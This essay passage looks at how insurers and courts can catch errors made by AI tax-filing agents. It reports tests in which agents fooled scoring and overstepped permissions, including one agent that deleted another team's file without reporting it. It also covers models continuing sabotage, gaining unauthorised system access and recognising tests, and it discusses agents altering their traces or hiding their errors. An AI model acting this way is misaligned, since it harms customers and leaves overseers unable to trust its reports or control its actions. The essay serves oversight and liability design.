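The best current models seldom cheat in tests of ordinary-looking tasks. The security company Gray Swan put agents through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, repeating each variant five times, and counted how often the agents fooled the scoring, defeated the purpose of the task or overstepped their permissions. In one case, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a file another team was still using and never reported it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 0.8% for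 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Because the rates differ so much, an insurer could learn a good deal just by asking which model an applicant uses.

UK AISI tested whether models would continue sabotage that was already under way at a simulated AI company. The rate was 7% for Claude Mythos Preview, 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and zero for Opus 4.7. AISI advises caution about these results because models increasingly recognise tests and the scenarios cover only some kinds of misconduct.

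Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of records of what its models did outside such scenarios. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts from training, evaluations and other internal work for signs of internet access, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about, in which models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and no others as severe. That is reassuring about break-ins, but a scan for web addresses wouldn't find an error such as a missed deduction. None of the transcripts came from customers' work, and an earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four incidents.

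None of these studies tested whether an agent's errors become harder to notice when a provider uses claims to train or select it. The evidence that current models would deliberately hide errors in routine work is weak. But the engineers who fixed the salary errors halved the claims without a dishonest model, so a low rate of cheating only partly addresses the concern.

### What insurers and courts can do

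The cheapest protection is a record that the agent can't change, such as the signed traces of Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues. Recording adds less than 80 milliseconds to an action, even with a signed copy for the customer, and costs under one cent a session, or less than $100 a year for all 10,000 tax returns. The researchers assume that the agent can't alter the recording software and doesn't hand work to another agent that lacks it. The record would show whether the agent asked about medical bills. It wouldn't prompt anyone to check the return, and an accurate record of a return with a missed deduction looks like any other record.

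Random audits find errors that customers overlook. They also avoid test awareness, because the agent does its ordinary work and the accountant chooses which returns to check only after they are filed. But measuring a change in the error rate is expensive. An accountant would have to check about 3,100 returns to tell an error rate of 1% from one of 0.5% with a 5% chance of a mistake in either direction. That would cost $250,000, nearly twice the provider's original premium of $130,000. Checking 1,000 returns would cost $80,000, but the insurer would miss a real improvement about one time in eight and, when the error rate hadn't improved, would conclude that it had about one time in five. Ten providers using the same agent in the same way could share the larger audit for $25,000 each.

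The insurer doesn't need such precision if it only wants to give the provider the right incentive. Checking a small random sample and imposing large penalties for errors, as described earlier, still does that, because making errors harder for customers to notice doesn't hide them from the accountant.

Audited returns are also better training material than claims, because they include missed deductions in their true proportion. But if the provider trains the agent on every audited return, the agent may improve only on the errors that accountants catch. The insurer could withhold half of the audited returns from the provider's engineers and use them only to measure the error rate. Errors that the accountants miss would remain in both halves.

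An inspector inside the company could find out what the provider trains its agent to do. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need the same access as employees, since tests of a finished model can't reveal problems that arose earlier in development. Apollo has taken steps towards doing this work itself, so it has an interest in the answer, but the reasoning applies well here. An inspector could see that the engineers were rewarding low claims and object before the next version came out, but still wouldn't know which returns were wrong. If an inspector cost $150,000 a year, an invented figure, hiring one would make sense for a large developer but not for the tax provider.

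When records are missing, courts can draw an adverse inference, assuming that the lost evidence would have hurt the party that should have kept it. American federal courts can do this for electronic records only if that party intended to deprive the other side of them. If an agent altered the trace without anyone's knowledge, the provider can say it had no such intent. A contract or statute could drop the intent requirement, but a poorly designed rule could make the provider pay for errors that never happened. Suppose ordinary technical faults destroy the traces of 1% of returns, affecting 100 customers. If the rule presumed a $5,000 error whenever a trace was missing, those customers could claim a total of $500,000, as much as all the agent's real errors cost.

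A narrower rule could require the customer to prove a loss first, and then presume only that the agent caused it. If the faults are random, those 100 returns contain about one error, with a 20% chance of being noticed, so the rule would cost the provider about $1,000 a year. It would cost more if traces tended to disappear when the work was bad, which is when customers need the rule. Neither rule helps a customer who hasn't noticed an error, or one whose trace is complete but false.

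The insurer can also delay the discount. Claims may have fallen because customers are noticing errors later, and a discount after one good year would reward that too. Instead of cutting the premium from $13 to $6.50, the insurer could keep charging $13 and refund the difference after three years if claims stay low. At the 8% cost of money used earlier, the delay costs the provider $1.56 a return. It protects the insurer against late claims, but it doesn't help the insurer detect errors that never surface.

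### Could the agent bear the loss itself?

Some writers propose giving agents property, so that a penalty would fall on the agent that chose the action. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law article, suggests an "Algorithmic Corporation", a legal entity that would be run by AIs and could own property, make contracts and go to court. It would own the computing power its AIs need to pursue their goals. The article predicts that the AIs running the company would share control only with AIs that have the same goals, and that the company would then respond rationally to the threat of liability.

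In Minghui Xu's *The Agent Economy* (2026), agents have their own digital wallets and build up a public score for past work. An agent without savings could pledge its score as collateral and lose some of it if it fails. Yet Xu also writes that nobody can shame an agent, imprison it or fine it in any meaningful way, and that machines have no drive of their own to survive or prosper. If so, it is hard to see why an agent would mind losing its score. Customers would still avoid an agent with a low score, but that penalizes whoever profits from the agent's work.

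The earlier formula for the size of a bond shows what the proposal depends on. It needs one more term, *w*, for how much the agent cares now about a dollar it would lose when the error surfaces:

*B* ≥ *g* / [*q* × (*e*₁ − *e*₀) × *w*]

Here *g* is what the agent gains from a shortcut, judged by its own goals and expressed in dollars. If *g* is $15 and *w* is 1, the bond must be at least $15,000, as it was for the provider. The minimum rises to $150,000 if *w* is 0.1, and no bond is large enough if *w* is zero.

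For *w* to be above zero, the agent must have goals that money serves, such as getting more computing power for future work. It must also still care about those goals when the error comes to light. A tax error may surface after 18 months, by which time the provider may have replaced the model twice. A model that cares only about finishing the current return loses nothing it cares about when someone empties an account next year. The agent also has to know that it is taking a shortcut, because a stake can't deter a mistake that the agent doesn't recognise.

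A model can act as if money matters. In Erlei's market experiment, liability was enough to stop a profit-seeking model from undertreating buyers. An agent that truly wanted to protect its savings could, like a company, either make fewer errors or make them harder to notice, and the second might be easier for it. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that seeks approval only to protect some other goal has no reason to keep satisfying graders who can no longer affect that goal. A stake therefore works best where people can check the agent's work, which is where they need it least.

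Højmark and colleagues suggest that their method would work for other tendencies too, so researchers could use it to test whether a stake matters to a given model. They could train one copy of the model to believe that forfeited money reduces its future computing power and another to believe that it doesn't, then compare how carefully the two work. If both made the same errors, the stake would not be deterring them.

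Until an agent passes such a test, its savings are useful mainly as a fund for paying victims, which an ordinary bond already provides. They could even make victims worse off. If only the agent's company were liable for its debts, a provider could put $30,000 into it, collect the profits for years, and leave customers with any losses above that amount. *How to Count AIs* would also require every AI action to be traceable to a human or company that the law can hold accountable. That requirement would protect customers only if the person or company identified still had to pay.
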